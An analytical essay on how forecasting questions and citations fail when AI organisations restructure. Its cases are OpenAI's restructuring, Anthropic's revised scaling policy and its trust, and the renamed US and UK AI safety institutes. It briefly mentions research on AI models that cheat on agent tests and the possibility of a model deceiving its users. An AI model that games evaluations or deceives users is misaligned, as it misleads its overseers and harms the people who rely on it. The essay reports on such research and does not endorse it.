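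Manifold's *Will the OpenAI Non-Profit become a major AI Safety research funder?* had a similar problem. It would resolve Yes if the nonprofit announced in 2025 that AI safety research would be one of its "main funding areas". In October Altman said the nonprofit would commit $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", in which he included technical safety, economic impact, cybersecurity and much else. One trader found this ambiguous and sold 17,656 mana worth of No shares, while another argued that it clearly meant Yes. After the deadline, the author had not resolved the question and the price was still 38%. No new announcement could count by then, so the price was an estimate of how the author would interpret "main funding areas".

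### Questions that anticipate another restructuring

Some question writers now provide for changes in OpenAI's form. Good Judgment Open's *Will shares of OpenAI trade publicly before 1 January 2027?* (2025) opened three days after the restructuring. The site promises further instructions if OpenAI changes its structure again or "is replaced by a successor in interest". This avoids committing to a bad rule in advance, but forecasters have to guess what the instructions will be. The approach works best if forecasters trust the site to follow the question's purpose, which is fairly clear in this case.

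Polymarket's *OpenAI $1t+ IPO before 2027?* sets rules in advance for changes in OpenAI's corporate form. If another entity acquires OpenAI, or OpenAI dissolves or merges into another entity before it lists its shares, the answer is No. In a "restructuring", the market is to follow the entity "legally recognized as OpenAI's successor", but the published sentence breaks off at the word "will". Even if the sentence were complete, the two rules could conflict. Companies sometimes restructure by merging into an empty company, as xAI's holding company did for tax reasons. If OpenAI did that shortly before listing, the merger rule would require a No, but under the restructuring rule the market would follow the successor, which might then list at over $1 trillion.

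Another Polymarket question, which Struct also records, was whether anyone would agree to acquire OpenAI in 2025. It covered OpenAI "or the nonprofit that controls OpenAI", and drew 579 traders and $77,000. Because this wording identified the nonprofit by its control of OpenAI, the question still applied after the nonprofit changed its name to the OpenAI Foundation. An agreement counted even if the deal later collapsed, so traders did not have to predict whether regulators would approve it.

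Metaculus' *Will OpenAI Inc. change its mission statement before the following years?* identifies the nonprofit by a legal name that it has since changed. The name change is easy to trace, but it is less clear whether the title refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation or the one in its tax filings. Forecasters gave a 7% chance of a change before 2025 and 28.3% before 2026. They probably had the certificate in mind, since the tax filings are often reworded and those chances would be low if they counted.

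It can help to split a question into parts. Manifold's *What stake will OpenAI's non-profit have in its for-profit arm, if restructured?* separated the nonprofit's share of the votes, the stock and the profits. Its three traders put them at 29%, 25% and 14%. The figure for stock was close to the 26% that the Foundation received, although the rules also required an estimate of the value of any warrants, and the Foundation has a warrant.

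The figure for votes is less useful. The rules counted the nonprofit's fraction of the votes but ignored "special terms" such as vetoes in narrow cases. The answer could be 100% if the Foundation's right to appoint the whole board counts as a vote, or about 26% if it counts as a special term. The author considered dual-class stock, warrants, AGI clauses and lawsuits, but left out the arrangement OpenAI chose.

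### Questions about what a document contains

A question writer can avoid disputes about control by asking only whether a document contains certain words. One example concerns merge-and-assist clauses, which are promises like the one in OpenAI's Charter to help a rival that is close to AGI. *Will the listed AI companies/labs have merge and assist clauses* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) asked Metaculus forecasters whether three AI developers would have such clauses on January 1, 2025. Seventeen people made forecasts, and Metaculus resolved the question only nine days after the target date, with Yes for OpenAI and No for Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

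The answer was easy to establish from a few published documents, but we can infer little from it about what OpenAI would do if a rival came close to AGI. A companion to jleibowich and will_aldred's question was whether OpenAI would trigger its clause to support another lab. The 27 forecasters gave a 1% chance that it would do so before 2026 and 12% before 2031. Those figures come closer to measuring the promise's practical value, although a low one could mean either that OpenAI would break the promise or that no rival would meet its conditions. The first question can also remain at Yes after the clause has stopped mattering, since OpenAI kept the Charter online while it adopted a newer set of principles.

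A question about a type of body takes slightly more judgment to resolve. *Will the listed AI companies/labs create a board risk committee* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) uses a description that no company had to adopt as a name. Metaculus again resolved Yes for OpenAI and No for the other two. OpenAI calls its committee the Safety and Security Committee, so whoever resolved the question presumably looked at what the committee did. That is a sensible way to read a generic term, and the answer would still hold if the committee were renamed. But a Yes shows only that the committee exists, and 21 forecasters had no way to say whether they expected it to restrain OpenAI.

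### Guarding against answers that meet only the letter

A clear question can still resolve in a way that misses its point. Suppose the question is whether any government will have nationalized "an AI lab" by a certain date, and the US government takes over General Motors to rescue the car industry. General Motors has researched self-driving cars, so a literal reader could answer Yes, even though the author wanted to know whether governments would take control of advanced AI.

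The question writer could require the company's main business to be AI. That excludes General Motors, but it may also exclude Google, which owns a leading AI lab but earns most of its money from advertising. The writer could instead require the government to act because of the company's AI work, but then whoever resolves the question has to judge the government's motives. Polymarket's 2025 rules on OpenAI have the same weakness as the General Motors question. They listed public benefit corporations by name, which made the market easy to settle but counted an outcome that many people would call a victory for the nonprofit.

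Another approach is to define organizations by a measurable activity. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), defines a "leading lab" as one that has, in the last two years, carried out a training run using computing power within two orders of magnitude of the largest run ever at the time. If the largest run had used 10²⁶ operations, a run of 10²⁴ would qualify. This definition would cover xAI's business under any of its names, and it would cover new companies that qualified without anyone having to update a list.

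A company's status under the definition can lag behind movements of staff. A lab that lost nearly all its engineers, as Inflection did, could still count as a leading lab for up to two years after its last large run. The engineers' new employer would not count as one until it had done a large enough run itself. Companies also don't always publish how much computing power they use, so the resolver may have to rely on outside estimates. Small errors in these estimates usually won't matter, because the threshold is as wide as a factor of 100.

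A wide threshold also has a drawback. Forecasters on another Metaculus question, listed with jleibowich and will_aldred's question on board committees, gave a 64% chance that at least one leading AI lab would have no internal safety team in 2026. One such lab is enough for a Yes, so the probability should rise as the definition covers more companies, even if safety work at the largest companies stays the same.

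Forecasters have also tried writing shared dictionaries of AI terms so that each author doesn't have to define them again. In one such dictionary, a job counts as automatable if a machine can outperform a median-skilled employee with up to six months' training, at no more than 10,000 times the cost. Each question cites a numbered version, so editors can improve an entry for later questions without changing its meaning for people who have already made forecasts. A symbol after a word marks any departure from the standard meaning.

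A shared definition of "control" would have helped Manifold's traders. But the editors would have had to decide whether it meant appointing directors, holding votes or owning stock, and the right choice depends on the purpose of each question. A mistake in a shared definition also affects every question that uses it.

### Leaving the answer to a council

Some questions can't be settled by definitions alone and need a judgment. A resolution council is a panel of experts who agree to make such judgments. It can rule on whether a lab could have built a certain system if it had tried, or whether a new test is as hard as one that researchers have stopped using. One question about whether AI would score 70% on a high-school mathematics exam could resolve Yes in three ways: a reported score on a named set of problems, a council's finding that a competent lab could very probably achieve it, or an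 equally impressive result on another test. These alternatives let forecasters focus on AI progress without worrying that researchers might lose interest in one exam.

*AI safety forecasting questions* relies on a council to answer many of its questions, including the size of the largest training run and the Chinese government's total spending on training AI models up to 2040. It warns that China will probably not disclose the spending figure, so the council must give its best estimate. This allows a question to be resolved even when nobody publishes the answer, but forecasters then have to predict the council's opinion, which brings back part of the problem in the calculation above. If council members are known to favor a certain view, a forecaster can score well by copying them.

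The council is also an organization that could change before it has to rule. Some of the questions are about the estimate it will give in 2050, and the list has "resolution council" in brackets where a name would go. The members will have to be replaced by then, and the questions include no rule for who would choose the new ones. A council is more dependable for a question that ends in a year or two, because its members will probably still be the people forecasters had in mind.

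### When a site annuls a question

A forecasting site can close a question without a Yes or No if the rules cannot produce a fair answer. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and follows their written text whenever possible. It resolves a question as Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened. Since April 2023, it has also been able to annul a question if the facts are clear but one of the question's key assumptions proved false. Neither kind of question counts toward forecasters' scores.

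Most disputes over OpenAI's structure belong in the second category, because everyone could read the terms and disagreed only about how the question applied to those terms. Metaculus argues that when two careful people reasonably understand a question differently, scoring it penalizes one of them without good reason. But annulling a question discards forecasters' work. *How many people will step down of OpenAI's Executives or Board* (quinoa, 2024) drew forecasts from 21 people on departures over two weeks, and they received no scores when Metaculus annulled it.

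Annulment also changes what a forecast means. In the earlier example, suppose the site promises to annul the question if the company restructures. Forecasters will be scored only if it does not restructure, so they should answer 10%, and the 16-point error disappears. But that example unrealistically assumed that a restructuring would not make the nonprofit more likely to lose control. If its chance of losing control is 30% with a restructuring and 10% without one, the overall chance is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 18%. Forecasters should still answer 10%, because the question excludes the case in which the nonprofit is most likely to lose control.

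Question writers can also cancel a question too early. The Manifold user who wrote the question on the nonprofit's stake planned to cancel it if the restructuring seemed to be off, and leaned toward doing so after OpenAI's announcement in May 2025. Five months later, OpenAI completed a restructuring that gave the nonprofit a definite stake.

### How often questions fail

The best recent figures come from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents wrote forecasting questions from news articles and company reports. The agents drafted 14,073 questions in autumn 2025. Other agents then checked each one for ambiguity, quality and whether a machine could resolve it. Only 1,499 remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates. Outside forecasters reviewed 149 of these and rejected 12 (8.1%) as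 ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

An expert also resolved 100 of the questions by hand after their deadlines and decided that three should be annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this that about 3.9% of the whole set needed annulment, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus. The sample is small, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 8.4%, so it is too early to conclude that machines write clearer questions than people do. The comparison also favors the machines because all their questions ended within about three months of being written, and few organizations change their form in that time. None of the three annulments involved such a change. In one case a government shutdown stopped data collection, and in the other two the permitted sources did not publish the figures needed.

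The AI agents were better at avoiding broken questions than at noticing them. As resolvers, they erred about 4.9% of the time, and two of the four errors in the sample were questions they answered Yes or No when they should have annulled them. They annulled only five questions in the full set, although an annulment rate of 3.9% implies about 58. All five annulments came from Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was called in only when three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro disagreed. The Gemini agents tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the rules allowed the source. If a site used such a resolver for a question about a company that had changed its form, it would probably get a confident Yes or No, and forecasters would have to guess which answer the resolver would give.

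## Anthropic: the company stays while its policy and trust can change

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has not gone through the kind of restructuring that made questions about OpenAI so hard to settle. It has been a public benefit corporation (PBC) since 2021 and remained one when it listed its shares in November 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, have also kept their names, but a text that cites them is at risk if their substance changes. Anthropic has rewritten the policy several times, and four of the five original trustees have left. The purpose in the company's charter has changed too. In 2021 it was to develop AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026), while later charters refer to humanity's long-term benefit.

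### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched increasingly dangerous capabilities with increasingly strict safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outstripped Anthropic's ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.

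That promise lasted through version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025. Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. Firstpost reports that Anthropic confirmed to Business Insider that it would no longer keep its commitment to pause scaling or delay new models when development outpaced its safety measures. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses. The contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", and risk reports with rules for external review. One appendix now contains notes on the safety levels, and another covers "Commitments Related to Competitors".

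The policy's amendment procedure did little to prevent changes. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust could advise against a change but could not veto it. Anthropic also had to publish a new version before it took effect. No government, customer or employee had to agree, whereas OpenAI cannot end its memorandum with California unless the attorney general agrees.

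Anthropic gave two main reasons for dropping the promise. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports the first, that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. The second was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The argument is strongest if Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes other developers safer, for instance because they copy its safeguards or governments learn from them. It is weaker if Anthropic's presence mainly makes its competitors hurry.

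Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. Strictly speaking, Anthropic amended a document that allowed for amendments. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, mainly by letting rivals get ahead. Anthropic had rivals in 2023 and could have made its promise conditional on their conduct from the start. Officials, customers and job applicants would then have known how much to rely on it. Anthropic may be right that pausing while rivals continue would do harm, but that doesn't help anyone who relied on the promise as originally written.

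The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, organized a statement by critics of Anthropic in November 2026. Anthropic's stock-market filing, published in October, gives little sign that the company will restore the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan, because Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. On this reading, Anthropic will not slow down alone and would accept most such limits only if they applied across the industry. The company and its critics therefore seem to agree on roughly what it will do, but they disagree about whether its reasons are good enough.

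### Citing a policy that changes

Anthropic keeps the current policy and its earlier versions at one web address, with the date each took effect. Version 3.1 took effect on April 2, 2026, version 3.2 on April 29 and version 3.3 on May 26. A moving reference, which follows the current version, therefore pointed to four texts within about three months, including the one that preceded version 3.1.

The table shows what this does to three texts, all written in January 2026, when version 2.2 was in force.

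| Text | Fixed reference to version 2.2 | Moving reference to the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| A law that requires Anthropic to follow the policy | The promise to pause remains a legal duty until the legislature changes the law | Anthropic ended its own legal duty on February 24 |
| A contract in which Anthropic promises a customer to follow the policy | The promise to pause continues unless the customer agrees to drop it | The customer lost the promise without having a say |
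| The question "Will Anthropic violate its Responsible Scaling Policy before 2027?" | Yes, if Anthropic keeps scaling when version 2.2 would have required a pause | No in the same situation, unless Anthropic violates the new version |

If the text cites only "Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy", somebody has to decide which column applies. A court would look for signs of what the drafters intended, such as whether they attached a copy. A forecasting site might have only the title to go on. The same uncertainty affects the OpenAI Charter, which two attorneys general cited by web address without a date. Anthropic's policy makes this uncertainty easy to avoid because each version has a number and its own file with a changelog. A drafter can cite "version 2.2, effective May 14, 2025", and a later reader can find it.

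A commitment tied to one version of the policy can become outdated. Version 2.2 contained safeguards designed for the models and threats of 2025. A law tied to it could force Anthropic to maintain procedures that its own safety staff consider outdated, alongside newer ones they think work better. A contract has the same problem, although two parties can amend one more easily than a legislature can amend a law.

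A moving reference avoids this but lets the company decide what it owes. This is a particular concern in legislation, and courts in some US states have refused to let a legislature adopt a private body's future amendments. California's law on frontier developers nevertheless uses a moving reference, so a developer can change part of its duty by changing its published framework.

A forecasting question about whether Anthropic will violate whatever policy is in force can give a perverse result. Anthropic made a violation less likely when it dropped a promise that it might have had to break. A forecaster who expected the company to abandon its commitments under pressure could be right and still lose. The question's writer could count it as a Yes if Anthropic either breaches a commitment or formally withdraws or weakens it, but then someone must judge what counts as weakening. Version 3.0 removed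 the promise to pause and set out rules for external review, and a supporter could argue that the second change outweighs the first. A question about one commitment would be easier to settle: "Will the policy in force on December 31, 2026 require Anthropic to pause training if its safeguards are inadequate, whatever its competitors do?"

Readers also need a practical way to notice changes. Anthropic's page offers redlines (copies with the changes marked) for versions 3.1 to 3.3, but lists none for version 3.0. The reorganization was so extensive that a redline might have been hard to follow, but anyone who checked only the redlines would have missed the removal of the promise to pause.

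### The trust's stock and its directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to make the board answer to someone besides investors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, public benefit corporation law alone does not make directors accountable to the public. The trust has five seats. Its trustees own no Anthropic stock, are paid only for their time, and choose new trustees in consultation with the company.

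The trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which pays nothing and has no vote on general matters but lets its holder elect and remove certain directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic as outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that this power was to grow until it covered a majority of the board. The schedule gave the trust one of five seats at first, two from July 2024 and three from November 2024. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026.

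Press accounts differ on what the trust can do beyond that. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. Both can be true if the trust acts through its directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that Anthropic must notify the trust before some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trust could then ask its directors to vote against the plan, or replace them if they refused, but this may take longer than the notice allows. Under the 2024 charter, the trust got five calendar days' notice before a transfer of shares with at least half the votes.

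Only Neil Buddy Shah remains of the first five trustees. Another of the five, Paul Christiano, left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the other current trustees as Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and Stubbs. The trustees had no stake in the company's profits, but in August 2026 one of them, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left directly for an executive job at Anthropic, and the fifth seat fell vacant. The current trustees may be excellent, but the trust no longer has two specialists in AI safety, as it once did.

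### Who can change the trust

Anthropic has always said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, an arrangement it calls a "failsafe". *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) argued that outsiders could not assess the trust without knowing how large that supermajority had to be and who held the votes. If stockholders could easily remove the trust's powers, the trustees might avoid doing anything stockholders disliked, and they would never have to use the failsafe.

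Stein-Perlman then got the company's charter from the State of Delaware. As Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, reports, changing the trust's rights in the charter required the support of at least 75% of the board as well as a stockholder vote. From November 2025, stockholders could reach the threshold in either of two ways:

- 85% of all the votes that stockholders may cast on general matters, not counting Class T
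- 75% of the founders' voting stock, 50% of the Series A stock (from an early funding round), and 75% of the other preferred stock with votes.

Before that date, the first route needed only 75%, and the second needed a simple majority of each group. Amazon and Google had invested heavily but held no voting shares, so their stock would not have counted.

The board requirement protects the trust well if the trust's directors are loyal to it. On a board of seven, 75% means six votes, so any two directors can block a change. The September 2026 charter also seems to protect the trust. The loops post found no provision in it that lets stockholders override the trust, and converting the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock requires the trust's consent.

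But a trust agreement separate from the charter governs the trust, and a voting agreement may affect how the trust chooses directors. Neither was public when loops wrote in early October 2026. Stein-Perlman thought stockholders' power more likely came from the trust agreement, partly because Anthropic's lawyers had written that it lets the company and some long-standing stockholders enforce it. Somebody has to be able to enforce a trust that exists for humanity in general, and investors can reasonably want protection from trustees who behave irresponsibly. Stein-Perlman accepted that some outside power over the trust might be justified, and objected mainly to the secrecy.

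### What changed when Anthropic listed its shares

Anthropic's listing preserved the trust's formal right to elect a majority of the board but gave the founders much more power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, states that Class T directors "will constitute a majority of the authorized members" of the board. A reverse split in September reduced the trust's holding from 1,000 Class T shares to one without changing its rights. The share has no expiry date, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

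A company owned by seven co-founders holds the only share of a new Class F stock, which has 50.1% of the votes on general matters however many other shares Anthropic issues. The founders' company can therefore decide who fills the three board seats that the trust does not control. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. Anthropic has also created Class E stock for its other employees, with votes only on limited matters.

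These new classes affect who can overrule the trust. If the old 85% threshold applied to the new voting structure, nobody could reach it without the founders, who would need about 70% of the remaining votes. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders now have an easier route, because they and the employees together can overrule the trust. The founders include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, whom the board is supposed to supervise. If the trust's directors tried to remove either of them, the outcome could depend on the people who work for them. At OpenAI in November 2023, most staff sided with the chief executive against the board. Anthropic's employees could instead resist a founder who abandoned safety, but assuming they would is risky.

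Zinner's chart of the board shows a further limit on the trust, which needs additional approval to fill one of its four seats. If that approval must come from outside the trust, the trust can fill only three of the seven board seats by itself, less than a majority.

The founders' advantage may not last. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report, says that founders can lose their place in the group if they quit, die or sell too many shares. Class F begins to end when no more than two founders "or their successors" remain. The trust would then face public shareholders with no controlling bloc, and its right to elect a board majority would matter more, without any change to Class T.

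The filing also gives "founder" a narrower meaning than it has in ordinary use. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company still considers it fair to call Mann a co-founder, although he is not in the voting group. A contract requiring the consent of "a majority of Anthropic's founders" could therefore mean four of seven people or five of eight.

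### Better tests of the trust's power

Forecasting whether the trust will still exist in 2028 would not show whether it can restrain Anthropic. It very likely will exist, because Class T has no expiry date. It would still exist even if it had two vacancies, its trustees always accepted management's candidates, and stockholders had rewritten the trust agreement.

A question about whether the trust has appointed a majority of the board could mean that it has ever done so or that its directors are a majority now. The trust gained the right to elect a majority in November 2024. Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors had become a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. On May 22 Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned, leaving three directors from the trust and three others. Under the charter, the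 chief executive could break a tie. The trust had once appointed a majority, but its directors no longer made up one. The seat was still vacant on October 7, more than four months later.

Outsiders also had trouble telling which directors the trust had appointed. Anthropic did not mention who had appointed Chris Liddell when it announced that he had joined the board in February. Readers of Stein-Perlman's post debated whether Anthropic was counting Liddell or Daniela Amodei as the trust's director, and loops later settled on Liddell by elimination.

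Better tests are whether the trust can act and whether it does. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, it generally has to report the election or departure of a director to the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days, which makes some of these tests easier to apply.

| Test | What a Yes would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On a given date, the trust's directors outnumber all the others in office | The trust's directors can win a vote if they agree | They may defer to management |
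| The trust fills each vacancy on the board within 90 days | The trust uses its main power promptly | Haste could produce weak appointments |
| The full trust agreement and all its amendments are public | Outsiders can see who can overrule the trust | Publication does not make the terms strong |
| Founders, employees and investors cannot remove the trust's powers without its consent | The trust can oppose them without risking its powers | Bad trustees would be hard to remove |
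| No trustee takes a job at Anthropic within two years of leaving | Trustees have less reason to please management | Some good candidates may refuse to serve |
| The trust elects or removes a director against management's public advice | The trust is willing to use its power | A No may only mean that they agreed |

The trust failed the test on vacancies in 2026, and it failed the test on later jobs because of Cuéllar's move. The test on public documents is the easiest for Anthropic to meet, and outsiders need those documents to apply the test on removing the trust's powers.

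An open disagreement with management would be the best evidence of the trust's independence, but even a strong trust might go years without one. Anthropic could provide evidence more often by publishing the trustees' advice on each new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy before the board votes. If the trustees advised against a change like the one in February 2026, readers could see whether the trust's directors voted for it anyway.

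## Renamed government bodies and a renamed technology

The US government office that tests AI models has changed its name faster than its work, unlike Anthropic's policy and trust, which kept their names while their contents changed. The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 its NIST web page was titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a third name, although a news item on the same page still used the second.

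The third name follows President Trump's order that federal agencies call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", a term most people in the field use for something that does not yet exist. A text about AI can therefore go out of date when an office it names is renamed or when an important word in it gets a new official meaning.

### From institute to center

Officials have described the 2025 change in two ways. According to NIST, Lutnick "re-established" the institute as CAISI, which could mean one body closed and another opened. The Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page mentions a plan to "reform the agency formerly known as" the institute, which sounds like one agency with a new name. Comparing the two bodies directly is better, because neither phrase settles whether CAISI is the institute's successor.

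| Feature | Institute in 2024 | Center in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Host agency | NIST | NIST |
| Basis | A Commerce Department decision, supporting President Biden's 2023 order on AI | A decision by the commerce secretary |
| Director | Elizabeth Kelly | Chris Fall |
| Stated purpose | The science of AI safety, and guidance on reducing risks | Voluntary standards, tests for national security risks, and US interests in AI abroad |
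| Power over companies | None beyond voluntary agreements | None beyond voluntary agreements |
| Developers with announced testing agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | The same two, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |

Staff and money are harder to compare. *US AI Safety Institute*, an online profile, puts the institute's initial budget at $10 million. The center has since looked for federal hires, guest researchers and nonprofit partners, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* credits the center with "a base of expertise", but argues that no federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth the government's plans require. It proposes a new national laboratory for AI. The center's recruiting and the federation's argument both suggest that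 the center had too few people for its work.

### The same mission or a different one

The testing work supports the view that only the name changed. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. When the center announced agreements with three more developers in May 2026, NIST described the earlier partnerships as "renegotiated" to reflect Lutnick's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's 2025 policy document. The announcement did not specify which terms had changed.

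By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It is unclear whether that total includes the institute's tests, such as those of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024. If it does, NIST counts the two bodies as one. The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce also continued through the change. At its launch, its experts came from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. As of May 2026, it had participants from more than ten agencies. The new agreements also allowed for testing in classified environments.

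The argument that the mission changed rests on the purpose of the tests. When Lutnick announced the center, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". The word "safety" does not appear in the center's list of duties. Those duties are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which suits a trade negotiator more than a testing laboratory. The list mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in the duty about adversaries' systems, although an American model could also deceive its users.

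The center's work is somewhat broader than that list. Its research blog covers models that cheat on tests of AI agents, a problem with models from any country. But it has also assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which fits the new interest in foreign competitors.

I would not choose between the two readings in general, because each is right about a different part of the office.

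The testing continued and grew, but the policy it serves changed. If a company promised to show new models to "the US AI Safety Institute" before release, the center is the obvious body to receive them. If a hospital's contract requires software that follows "the US AI Safety Institute's guidance on safe development", the hospital can't assume the center will keep that guidance up to date.

The change from CAISI to CAISSI is much closer to a pure renaming. The duties are nearly the same as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

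### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes Clayton's new role as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. The Force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026).

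The center's place under the Force is unclear. Its web page still places it within NIST, and its list of duties does not mention the Force. One duty is to coordinate with the intelligence agencies and the White House's science office on evaluations. This gives the center a route to Clayton, but the duty predates the Force. The Force's most concrete step so far gives work to private firms rather than to the center. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Force set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. Drafters who need a government tester should therefore not treat the Force as the center's replacement merely because it is newer and more senior.

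The Force's name is also easy to confuse with that of the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force. That task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and is its main link to Clayton's group, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, appears to credit Clayton's group with corporate compliance guidance that the Justice Department's task force issued. Forecasters could also confuse the two groups when answering a question about what "the Super Intelligence Task Force" will publish.

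### The UK institute and the international network

The UK's institute changed its name with less disruption. It opened in November 2023 and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which let it keep the abbreviation AISI. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office.

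The department, the core staff and the testing work stayed in place. The institute also still studies how people might lose control of AI systems, which many researchers would call safety work. A pledge to give "the UK AISI" early access to models still works because the abbreviation fits both names, but anyone who expected the institute to check models for bias has lost that check.

Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. A year later, neither the American nor the British member had "safety" in its name. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A contract that accepts test results from "any member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes" should still work, because the group and its purpose are easy to trace. But the new name makes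 it easier for a country to join with a body that measures AI systems and has no responsibility for safety. The contract would then accept that body's results too.

### What the order on "Super Intelligence" changes

Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on September 29. It directs executive departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the order applies only to future documents, and existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording until someone with the authority to amend them does so.

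The order also leaves the scope of the law unchanged, because it defines Super Intelligence as whatever section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code calls artificial intelligence. That definition includes email spam filters, since it covers any machine-based system that can pursue human-defined objectives by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments.

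*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the one in the statute. The deadline was November 28. It is not clear what, if anything, Kratsios submitted, and on December 6 Giella still used the order's definition to explain the term. Replacing the statutory definition would create a small drafting problem, because the order would then rely on a definition of "artificial intelligence" that no longer existed.

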